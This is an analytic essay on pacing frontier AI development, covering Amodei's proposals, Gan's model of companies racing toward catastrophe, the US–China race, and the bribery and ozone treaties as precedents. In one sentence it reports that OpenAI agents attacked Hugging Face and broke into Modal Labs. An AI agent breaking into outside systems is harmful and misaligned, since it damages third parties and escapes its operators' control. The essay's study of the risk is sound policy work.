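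The political scientist Dave Karpf made a related point against Amodei's September plan. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. This is a good objection to evaluators whom a company has invited in and can ask to leave. It is weaker against the November principles, which would legally require the evaluators and let a regulator act on what they find.

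### Three companies under a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much difference a common rule on speed might make. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and customers use the rest.

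A company that cuts the share of its computing power used for research slows down by proportionally less. Four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research, and every company's total computing power doubles every six months regardless, so a company that slows down has more computing power later. If all three companies cut their research share from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff period grows only from 18 to 22 months.

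The danger comes partly from having a capable model in use, which adds some risk every month, and partly from each further step in capability. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. Slowing down gives safety research more time but also adds months of exposure, so it helps only if the first effect is larger, which it is under Gan's main assumptions. Three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the second half of the capability scale, which racing companies get through in about three months.

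A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the future value of all of them. A company deciding whether to speed up counts only its own loss, a third of the total, but keeps the whole benefit of finishing earlier. Speeding up also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, because a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

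Gan expresses this as the amount of danger that one more month of delay has to remove before a company will accept it. The amount removed, V, is the reduction in the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly rates of danger over the whole period). Under a common rule, the industry loses only the discount rate r, 0.25 percent, from a month's delay, because one of the three companies wins the prize however slowly they all go. The industry should therefore keep slowing down while V is above 0.25 percent.

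A racing company counts only V/3. It weighs this against the same 0.25 percent, plus 2.5 percent for its reduced chance of winning the prize. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least about 8.3 percent, 33 times as much as under the common rule. For N companies, the condition is V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where κ is how strongly a head start affects the contest (7.5 percent a month here) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

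| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company holds back alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals 20 | 57% |
| Common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three companies holds back alone, it reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 27 percent as much as if all three held back equally. Its rivals slow down somewhat but still finish about four years earlier than it does. Milder restraint by one company is no more effective. If one company cuts its research share to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do. If the prize were smaller, a small cut by one company would lead its rivals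 to speed up.

Companies race partly because they compete for first place and partly because each ignores some of the danger its own research adds. The share of the racing due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize first stops depending on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each company first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of that reduction. Gan's average over the two orders is 65 percent. The two causes reinforce each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the damage needs a much smaller prize to make speed worthwhile.

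The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. The group offered them as judgments. Gan also assumed the 50 percent research share and the size of the prize, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose that share. The model therefore gives a rough estimate of what a common rule would change if companies raced this fast and safety research worked as well as Gan assumes, but it doesn't show that companies will race this fast.

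If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. By Gan's formula, the takeoff period under the rule would still be about 48 months, but the rule would remove 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, 50 percent is not a stable choice for the companies at any strength of contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median chances of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, though those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous.

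The common rule in the last row of the table would also be close to a halt in research, which goes well beyond what Amodei proposes. It looks attractive partly because the model includes almost no downside to waiting. The model omits customers' benefits from better AI models, to which Amodei gives a lot of weight. He mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. The model also omits the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies, and including it would favour going slower.

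### Audits that leave speed alone

Gan applies the model to the White House accord and finds that the accord would not slow the companies down, because each would gain as much from speed as before. Turning the accord into law would make its audits binding but would not change how much the companies gain from speed.

Audits might still make companies take more care. If they led every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But because better safety makes speed less dangerous, the companies would also raise the share they use for research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the computing power from customers. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

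Similarly, if audits make safety research more productive, companies speed up and lose part of the safety gain. A 25 percent improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63 percent if they kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. In the cases Gan examined, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Audits are therefore worth having in this model, but they reduce the risk far less than a limit on speed does.

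This is a fair criticism of the accord, OpenAI's June framework, and much of what Amodei proposed in June, but his November principles do address speed. The more useful a company's new model is for research, the more the waiting period would slow the company. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, the company would do as much research in 90 days with the old model as in 75 days with the new one, so it would lose 15 days. If the new model would triple the speed of research, the company would lose 60 days. With a 14-day wait, it would lose about 2 days in the first case and 9 in the second.

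The wait therefore slows developers little when AI contributes little to research, and a lot when it contributes most, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is needed. It also limits how fast a race can go. If each model has to build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year however quickly the work goes, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26, which is hardly a limit.

Enforcing the wait could be difficult. Anthropic's own version lets staff use the new model at once for safety and security work, so an evaluator has to distinguish that work from capability research. The two overlap because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. As in Ostrom's example of the herders, a rule deters little if the enforcer often can't tell a breach from compliance.

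The thresholds would tie a company's speed to its safety, so a company would have to do more safety work to go faster. But a regulator would have to decide how much safety is enough for a given capability, and if it set the standard too low, companies could race as they did before.

### Whether the rule would protect the leaders

The companies that ask for regulation are also the ones in the lead. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that suit it, and of damaging start-ups in the process. Critics who want more regulation than Sacks does are also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race.

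Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's AI safety law. His November principles would also cover only companies at or near the frontier. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the cost of compliance. They may be right, because a large regulated developer can pass some of its obligations on to the smaller firms that build on its models.

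The details of the November principles do not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. An incumbent seeking protection would want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields companies that comply with it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. In June, Anthropic had accepted in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that federal law could override state law on the specific safety functions it covered, so the company has since moved further from what such an incumbent would want.

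The waiting period might favour companies that are behind. Anthropic applies its own waiting period to models that advance the frontier. If the law did the same, the leader would have to delay each new model, while a company catching up would not. Licences and thresholds are more likely to help incumbents, since a new entrant would need a large safety team and a good relationship with the regulator before it could train a competitive model.

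In Gan's model, having two companies instead of three lowers the research share from 50 to 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, while having four raises the chance to 81 percent. A rule that drove out a competitor could therefore reduce the danger by protecting the remaining companies from competition, and a regulator who believed the model would have a reason to let that happen. Someone who worries about both catastrophe and concentrated power would do better with a rule that limits every company's speed and leaves the market open to new ones.

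Suspicion of Amodei's motives affects whether Congress will pass a rule, though it doesn't settle whether the rule would work. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

### Removing foreign rivals from the race

Gan's model has three companies under the same government, and no foreign developers who could finish first or cause the catastrophe. This matters for one of its more surprising results, that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace without any regulator if each immediately published all its findings about capabilities. No company could then get ahead of the others, and research by any of them would add to a danger they all shared. But foreign developers could read the findings too, as Gan acknowledges, so publishing them might speed up the race abroad.

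Amodei offered a way to justify leaving foreign developers out of a national rule. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he appeared with Hassabis, who expected powerful AI to take longer. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline, but that it was hard to slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, because an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he argued, the contest would be between him and Hassabis rather than between America and China, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out.

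The remark was about two companies reaching an understanding. The written version of the argument, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared the same month and adds a role for government. It argues that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully, and that a common legal framework could then deal with the race among their own companies. This does not require China's agreement, because the chip restrictions are meant to slow Chinese developers enough that an American rule could work for a while without covering them.

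If this works, the dependence claim is false for as long as the buffer lasts. The American government can punish any company that breaks its rule, and has no reason to drop the rule for fear of a rival that cannot catch up. But Amodei's reasoning also partly supports the claim. He thinks companies can hold back if chip controls keep foreign rivals behind. If the controls failed to do that, his reason for racing would be much the same as that of anyone else who worries about China. His September plan therefore included both export controls and a deal with China to limit how fast AI improves itself, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

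The buffer also limits how strict the national rule can be. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by 4 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent, and a 12-month delay lowers it to 47 percent. Lowering it to 6 percent takes a 51-month delay, far longer than any lead Amodei claims. A government that refused to fall behind could therefore get only part of the benefit unless chip controls extended the lead by years.

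Even a secure lead would not protect a country from accidents elsewhere. A catastrophe at any one of Gan's companies ruins all of them, and a catastrophe in one country could likewise ruin the others. Chip controls may delay that danger, because a developer with less computing power takes longer to build a dangerous model. But they may also give that developer less reason to be careful if it has to hurry to catch up.

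## The view that national restraint depends on restraint between states

Amodei's plan asks the American government to hold its own companies back while Chinese companies carry on. Many people doubt that any government would do that for long. Their argument for the dependence claim has three premises:

1. If a state restrains its own developers, foreign rivals catch up or pull ahead.
2. The state fears that loss more than it values the added safety.
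3. Nobody can enforce an agreement that would make the rivals hold back too.

The state therefore repeals the rule, weakens it or never adopts it, and its companies race again.

Premises 1 and 2 weigh the lead a country loses under a rule against the safety it gains. Suppose a rule shortens a country's lead by m months, and its government values each month at v and the added safety at S. The government keeps the rule only if S is greater than m × v. If the rule shortens the lead by two months and each is worth 5, the added safety has to be worth more than 10. If the rival country accepted an equally strict rule, m would fall to about zero and even a small gain in safety would be enough, but premise 3 means the government can't assume the rival will do so.

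The premises don't quite prove the conclusion. Confidence or repeated dealings can sometimes replace an enforcer, so the argument also needs the assumption that states will not jointly restrain themselves without one. Some people who accept the three premises think states never will, and conclude that America should race. Others think inspections could largely replace an enforcer, and want a treaty.

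### The case against slowing down

Vice President J.D. Vance set out the Trump administration's position at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Two of his remarks there do not depend on what China does. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He said it would be won with power plants and chip factories. The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025) also reports his warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

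By September 2026, President Trump was basing his argument mainly on the race with China. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that America was ahead and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He also argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson was more open to "some guardrails", but said that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat. In June, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", had warned that overregulation could make America lose a lead of six to nine months, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

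These statements fit the dependence claim well, but others do not. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes Trump as calling the companies' concerns "a hoax" and saying robots will not take over the world. A government that sees no danger sets S at zero, so it would reject a speed limit even if China adopted the same one. Sacks had a different objection. He told companies frightened by their own models to slow down without waiting for "anyone else's permission", and pointed out that they could face huge liability claims after a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, the companies don't need a national rule.

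China's public position also makes it harder to attribute the administration's refusal to fear of China alone. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) writes that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Supporters of the administration can reply that Chinese talk of rules is a trap.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) develops that reply into the strongest case for racing that analysts outside the government have made. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They expect that American law would make American companies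 obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

This goes further than premise 3. Under the payoffs used earlier for two rivals, America would get 0 for holding back alone, while China would get 4. The courts and agencies that could end the race among American companies would also hold America to a promise that China was breaking.

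Dodge and Hochberg cite two precedents. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to punish it, and the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of complying with arms treaties. They also think inspections of AI would fail, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help design a protein without any change in a stockpile that an inspector could count. (According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part that makes this point.) They advise going as quickly as possible and denying China advanced chips, the tools to make them and cloud access to them.

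Dodge and Hochberg's case for export controls weakens their case for speed. They cite estimates that the hold America and its allies have on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could achieve the longer end. If so, America could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, as Amodei argues. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that the present controls have serious gaps. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

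There is also a tension, though not a contradiction, in their thinking that chip tracking is good enough for export controls but too unreliable for a treaty. They want to control even the chips that have already left the factory, which requires knowing where those chips are, and a treaty's inspectors would need much the same information. But export controls can work imperfectly and still slow China, whereas a treaty that misses one large secret project could give the lead to a country that cheats.

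Dodge and Hochberg also assume that America would keep its word. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* argues instead that Trump's actions and rhetoric have ruled out any agreement based on trust in America. If each government expects the other to cheat, both have a reason to cheat first.

### The case for a treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept much of this reasoning but favour the opposite policy. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI. They want countries to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), potentially for decades.

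They argue that national law is not enough. A superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten everyone, wherever a company built it. If America paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only America and China paused, another country would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. National licensing would not solve the problem either, because regulators, like the companies, don't know how to make such a system safe.

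Trump thinks that the drawbacks of restraint at home are too great. Scher and colleagues instead argue that it would achieve too little, because a foreign company would soon build the same dangerous system, which makes S small. They list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their treaty, but consider it worth accepting to avoid even a 10 percent chance of human extinction. They therefore accept premise 2 only as a description of how governments behaved in 2025, when in their judgement neither America nor China was worried enough to stop. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger.

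Scher and colleagues' conclusion also depends on how long safety research will take. If it needs decades, a six-month pause achieves almost nothing. If an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei believes, six months is a useful part of that time. Someone could therefore agree with them about China and still think a national pause worthwhile.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also worried about acting alone. They wrote that each company "and country" was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", which helps explain why they did not ask for a domestic law. Axios reported that one of them, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

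Pressure not to slow down alone does not make doing so impossible. The computer scientist John Schulman, who also signed, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the American government got involved. Countries can also prepare for a treaty without immediate restraint. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that America and China jointly prepare verification measures and that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America.

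Anthropic had set similar conditions in June. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes its view that a meaningful slowdown would require leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Otherwise "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a company that continued while others paused could take the lead. Goldstein adds that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China, and he attributes China's interest in safeguards largely to a wish to weaken America's advantage. Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control for similar reasons, but Goldstein still prefers a collective effort to doing nothing.

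The broadest condition came from a question put to Hassabis at Davos in January. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he replied, "I think so." He did not say that he would reject a pause with fewer members. Taken literally, the condition would let one country prevent a pause by staying out, but the number of countries whose participation matters may be small. Scher and colleagues think that America and China together could probably bring in nearly all the others.

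Some advocates of international limits see a case for regulating domestically first. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation. A few weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the same group in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that it may be good to start with domestic rules and then extend them abroad. They think the United States could require its companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation.

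### What "depends entirely" could mean

People who say that national restraint depends entirely on foreign restraint may mean any of these claims:

- No government can adopt a national rule unless its rivals hold back.
- A government can adopt such a rule, but it achieves nothing.
- The rule may achieve something, but it does not last.

The claim about adoption would be refuted if even one government adopted a binding rule while its rivals were free to race. California passed its AI safety law without waiting for China, so the claim has to be limited to national governments, or to rules that slow development. A White House ban in June 2026 comes closer to refuting it. Garekar reports that the White House banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. China took no matching step.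 But the ban covered only one company, and the government had to use export control law because it had no AI safety law. Goldstein describes the ban as an order to cut off foreign nationals' access, which a government might also issue to protect its lead.

The lack of an American speed limit does not prove the claim about adoption either. Congress is divided, and AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Congressional division or donor influence could block a rule even without Chinese competition. A strict limit in China would help test the claim. If Washington still refused to adopt one, something other than Chinese competition would be preventing it.

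The claim that a national rule achieves nothing while other countries race would be false if the rule prevented an accident at home or delayed dangerous capabilities worldwide. Lifland and colleagues expect some worldwide delay. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American models (a practice called distillation), so weaker American models would give them less to learn from. Any American algorithms and models they stole would also be worse.

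If the rule cut American developers to half speed and Chinese developers kept their old speed, the Chinese would gain half a month on the Americans every month. But if a third of Chinese progress comes from copying and slows in proportion, Chinese developers would fall to five sixths of their old speed and gain only a third of a month every month. Premise 1 would still be true, but the Americans would lose less of their lead and both countries would be delayed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that relies on such copying, in which smuggled chips and stolen advances keep the gap in models to one or two years. If Chinese progress did not slow after a long American slowdown, Lifland and colleagues would be wrong that slowing American developers also slows Chinese ones.

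It takes longer to test whether national rules last. A government that enforced a rule for years while foreign rivals narrowed the gap would refute the claim that they do not, while repeal soon after a rival caught up would support it. Trump revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025 and told agencies to plan for continued American dominance. This is weak evidence for the claim, because presidents often cancel the orders of a predecessor from the other party, including on subjects unrelated to foreign competition. A fairer test would compare how long AI rules last with how long safety rules last in industries with few foreign rivals.

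A temporary rule can still be useful. If a two-year limit delayed the most dangerous models until developers had better safeguards, it would have achieved much of its purpose even if Congress then repealed it. Amodei's plan to use America's lead as a buffer requires a rule that lasts through the most dangerous period, but the rule need not be permanent.

### Cheap rules and dangers at home

The claim that national restraint depends on restraint between states is least convincing for rules that barely slow development, such as disclosure requirements. Because m is close to zero for these rules, a government can keep them even if it places little value on safety. Trump accepted independent audits in the September accord without asking China for anything, although the accord is voluntary. Defenders of the claim can answer, as Gan does, that such rules barely change the race. If so, the claim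 applies mainly to limits on speed.

Amodei wrote that slowing AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. But he was describing a limit that America and its adversaries would accept together, which he compared to treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each country's deterrent. A country that slowed down alone would give up more strategic advantage.

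Premise 2 is doubtful when the danger falls on the country that races. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also broke into Modal Labs, and both targets are based in New York. Chinese restraint would not have prevented those attacks, but an American rule on how companies contain their models might have. The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" also doesn't follow if the winner can't control what it has built.

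How much a government values safety can also change with public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. That month, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down" to protect the American people. A government that agreed with him might keep a rule that Trump would repeal, even if China's behavior did not change.

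Premise 2 also depends on what a lead is worth. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* argues that if China developed economically transformative AI first, the gap between the two economies could grow exponentially and weaken America's ability to deter China. By contrast, an article in Lawfare argues that military competition will have no finish line and that a temporary lead will bring only minimal rewards. A country could win such a race for good only by permanently disabling its rival through conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation.

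Others think Washington exaggerates the race itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the argument that China will win if America slows down "complete BS". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to China's 2017 national AI plan and argues that the race narrative has crowded out useful policy. Silicon Valley companies helped spread these fears, which is a reason to check them but doesn't make them false.

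If AI began to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could become very large, which would support ChinaTalk's argument. But the leading country's developers would also have less time to notice and fix a dangerous model, so S would rise along with v.

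## The view that one country's rule can lead others to adopt it

A national rule may change how foreign governments behave, a possibility left out of the argument that restraint among a country's AI developers depends on restraint abroad. If American limits on AI developers led China to adopt similar ones, that dependence would remain, but the US government could start alone instead of waiting for a treaty.

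Countries have followed one another like this before. The United States outlawed foreign bribery by its own companies in 1977 and banned ozone-destroying gases in most spray cans in 1978, and other governments later accepted similar rules by treaty. The bribery treaty came twenty years after the American law and the ozone treaty nine years after the American ban. Both delays are long compared with any American lead in AI.

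### Four routes from a national rule to restraint abroad

A company bound by a rule that its foreign competitors don't face can ask its government either to repeal the rule or to get it extended to those competitors. When repeal looks unlikely, asking for extension makes more sense, so an industry that would normally oppose a treaty has a reason to lobby for one.

The political scientist David Vogel described a second route, through trade, in *Trading Up* (1995). German carmakers sold many cars in California, so they had to meet its strict emission limits. When the European Community debated stricter limits in the 1980s, the German companies were more willing to accept them than French and Italian ones, which had less experience building cleaner cars.

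A government can use market access more deliberately, by closing its market to anyone who doesn't comply. With the payoffs used earlier for two rivals, a state that races while the other holds back gets 4 instead of 3. If it would also lose access to the other's market by racing, and it values that access at more than 1, it does better to hold back. The lost sales have the same effect as the expected penalty F, although no authority above the two states imposes them.

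Closing markets to countries outside an agreement works better when many countries do it together. Suppose a country saves 5 units by staying out but loses 1 unit in trade for every member that refuses to buy from it. It stays out while the agreement has four members and joins once there are six. A country with a large home market loses less when each member stops buying from it, so the agreement needs more members before it joins.

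A third route is through the promises governments make to each other. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiation between states as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with foreign governments, but they also need approval from legislatures, companies and voters at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval a country's "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. He also distinguished deliberate cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader sincerely makes a promise but can't keep it.

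An American president who promised China a speed limit today could easily end up in that position, because no AI safety law gives the government the power to make companies comply. A national rule would supply that power, and it might also enlarge the American win-set, since companies that already have to go slowly lose little from a treaty that slows their rivals too.

But control over companies only shows that a state can keep its promise. China's government has plenty of control, and American sceptics doubt whether it intends to do so. A paper from Dodge's think tank, NIPP (2026), argues that China uses state power to avoid its obligations under trade agreements, gaining access to markets where courts enforce the treaties while protecting its own market. If that is right, conditional market access also works less well than the arithmetic suggests, because China may get the access without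 complying.

Another objection to going first is that a country that has already slowed down has less to offer in a negotiation, and its rival may benefit without slowing down itself. The fourth route, a law that tightens or lapses depending on what other countries do, is one answer. A rival that expects the law to lapse if it races has to compare joint restraint, worth 3, with joint racing, worth 1.

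The rival still gets 4 in each round that the law stays in force without foreign restraint, so a long deadline weakens the threat, as hidden racing does. If the law lapses after one such round, the rival does better by joining when d, the value of the next round relative to the present one, is at least 0.33. That threshold rises to 0.80 with a deadline of five rounds and 0.90 with ten. A short deadline puts more pressure on the rival but leaves less time to negotiate.

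A conditional commitment also has to offer other countries something they want. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent by 2020. It offered to raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable commitments, but it never adopted the higher target.

### Foreign bribery

After the Watergate scandal, more than 400 American companies admitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission that they had made questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million. Lockheed had paid a Japanese prime minister to help sell its aircraft. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. It covered American companies and the few foreign ones with shares listed in the United States. Other competitors could keep bribing foreign officials, and Germany let companies deduct such bribes from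 their taxable income until the late 1990s.

American executives said they would lose contracts because of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. In a 1981 survey by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, more than 30 percent of companies doing business abroad said they had lost some.

The economist James Hines looked for these losses in trade and investment figures in *Forbidden Payment* (1995). He compared the growth of American business after 1977 in countries rated high and low for corruption, allowing for their economic growth. American activity fell back in the more corrupt countries, with signs of the decline in direct investment, capital per worker, joint ventures and aircraft exports. Hines concluded that the Act had weakened American companies without much reducing bribery, because foreign competitors took their place. His estimates measure a relative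 decline and don't give a total for the business lost.

Other researchers found smaller effects or none. John Graham (1984) found no loss of American market share in corrupt countries, and Paul Beck, Michael Maher and Adrian Tschoegl (1991) found a small effect on exports, limited to countries outside Latin America. Shang-Jin Wei's *How Taxing Is Corruption on International Investors?* (1997) is the hardest to reconcile with Hines's findings. Wei found that American investors did avoid corrupt countries, but not clearly more than investors from other rich countries, who were still free to bribe. Hines's investment figures also run from 1977 to 1982, a period that includes the Iranian revolution, an oil shock and the start of the Latin American debt crisis, all of which could also have discouraged American investors. A modest loss seems more likely than a large one.

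Companies tried to weaken the law before they tried to extend it to other countries. In 1981 the Senate passed a bill to loosen it, but the House did not. In 1988 Congress relaxed parts of the law and told the president to seek a similar ban from the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

Other governments showed little interest until the Clinton administration pressed them. By then, corruption scandals in Italy and France had made bribery embarrassing for European politicians, and a new campaign group, Transparency International, was publicising it. France and Germany insisted on a binding treaty instead of the quicker recommendation that the United States wanted. Some Americans took this for a delaying tactic. OECD members and five other countries signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, almost exactly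 twenty years after President Carter signed the American law.

The convention could normally take effect only once five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60 percent of the ten's exports, had ratified it. No exporter therefore had to fear being bound alone, as Americans had been since 1977. The threshold written into the treaty was the negotiators' estimate of Schelling's k.

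In 2022, Transparency International rated only two signatories, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers. American prosecutors also pursued foreign companies that used American capital markets. Siemens, a German engineering company with shares listed in New York, paid American authorities $800 million in 2008 over bribes in many countries.

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new investigations under the Act for 180 days. He wrote that excessive enforcement harmed "American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security". The department resumed enforcement in June under guidelines that prioritized cases where bribery hurt American companies or helped drug cartels.

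The timing of the pause fits badly with the dependence claim, although a government did relax a rule for fear of foreign competition. The Act survived for twenty years when hardly any competitor was under a similar law, and Washington suspended it after more than 40 countries had joined the convention. Trump could still point to China, which is not a member and has rarely enforced its own ban on foreign bribery. Not all the other members followed him. In March 2025, British, French and Swiss prosecutors formed a joint anti-corruption taskforce.

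Bribery did its damage slowly, since a company that lost one contract might win the next. It usually had little military value, though in 2006 Britain cited national security when it dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's sales to Saudi Arabia, despite having signed the anti-bribery convention. Compliance was also hard to check because both sides to a bribe want to hide it, but payments leave traces in accounts and employees sometimes report them.

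### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use. The US government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when many consumers had already stopped buying them and cheap substitutes existed. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but the European Community only capped its production capacity and cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 percent.

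The American ban did not lead directly to a treaty. CFC use in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit it in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the plan. They argued that American limits would shift business to foreign producers and do little for the ozone layer, which is much the same as the dependence claim.

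In September 1986 the Alliance changed its position and supported an international limit on CFC production. DuPont, the world's largest producer, said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes the change in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). An environmental group's lawsuit was forcing the EPA to decide on further domestic limits, so American companies might soon face another rule that didn't apply to their foreign competitors. British scientists had also reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, though nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it.

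A less generous explanation is that DuPont hoped to profit from the substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and a worldwide limit would help it sell the substitutes, which were more expensive. Both explanations are plausible, and the lobbying route does not require companies to have good motives.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nine years after the aerosol ban and nine months after formal talks began. They agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and later to end it. Members had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries outside the protocol, so staying out became less attractive with every country that joined. China and India also wanted help with the costs. In 1990 members created a fund of $160 million, with another $80 million to come if those two joined.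 China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

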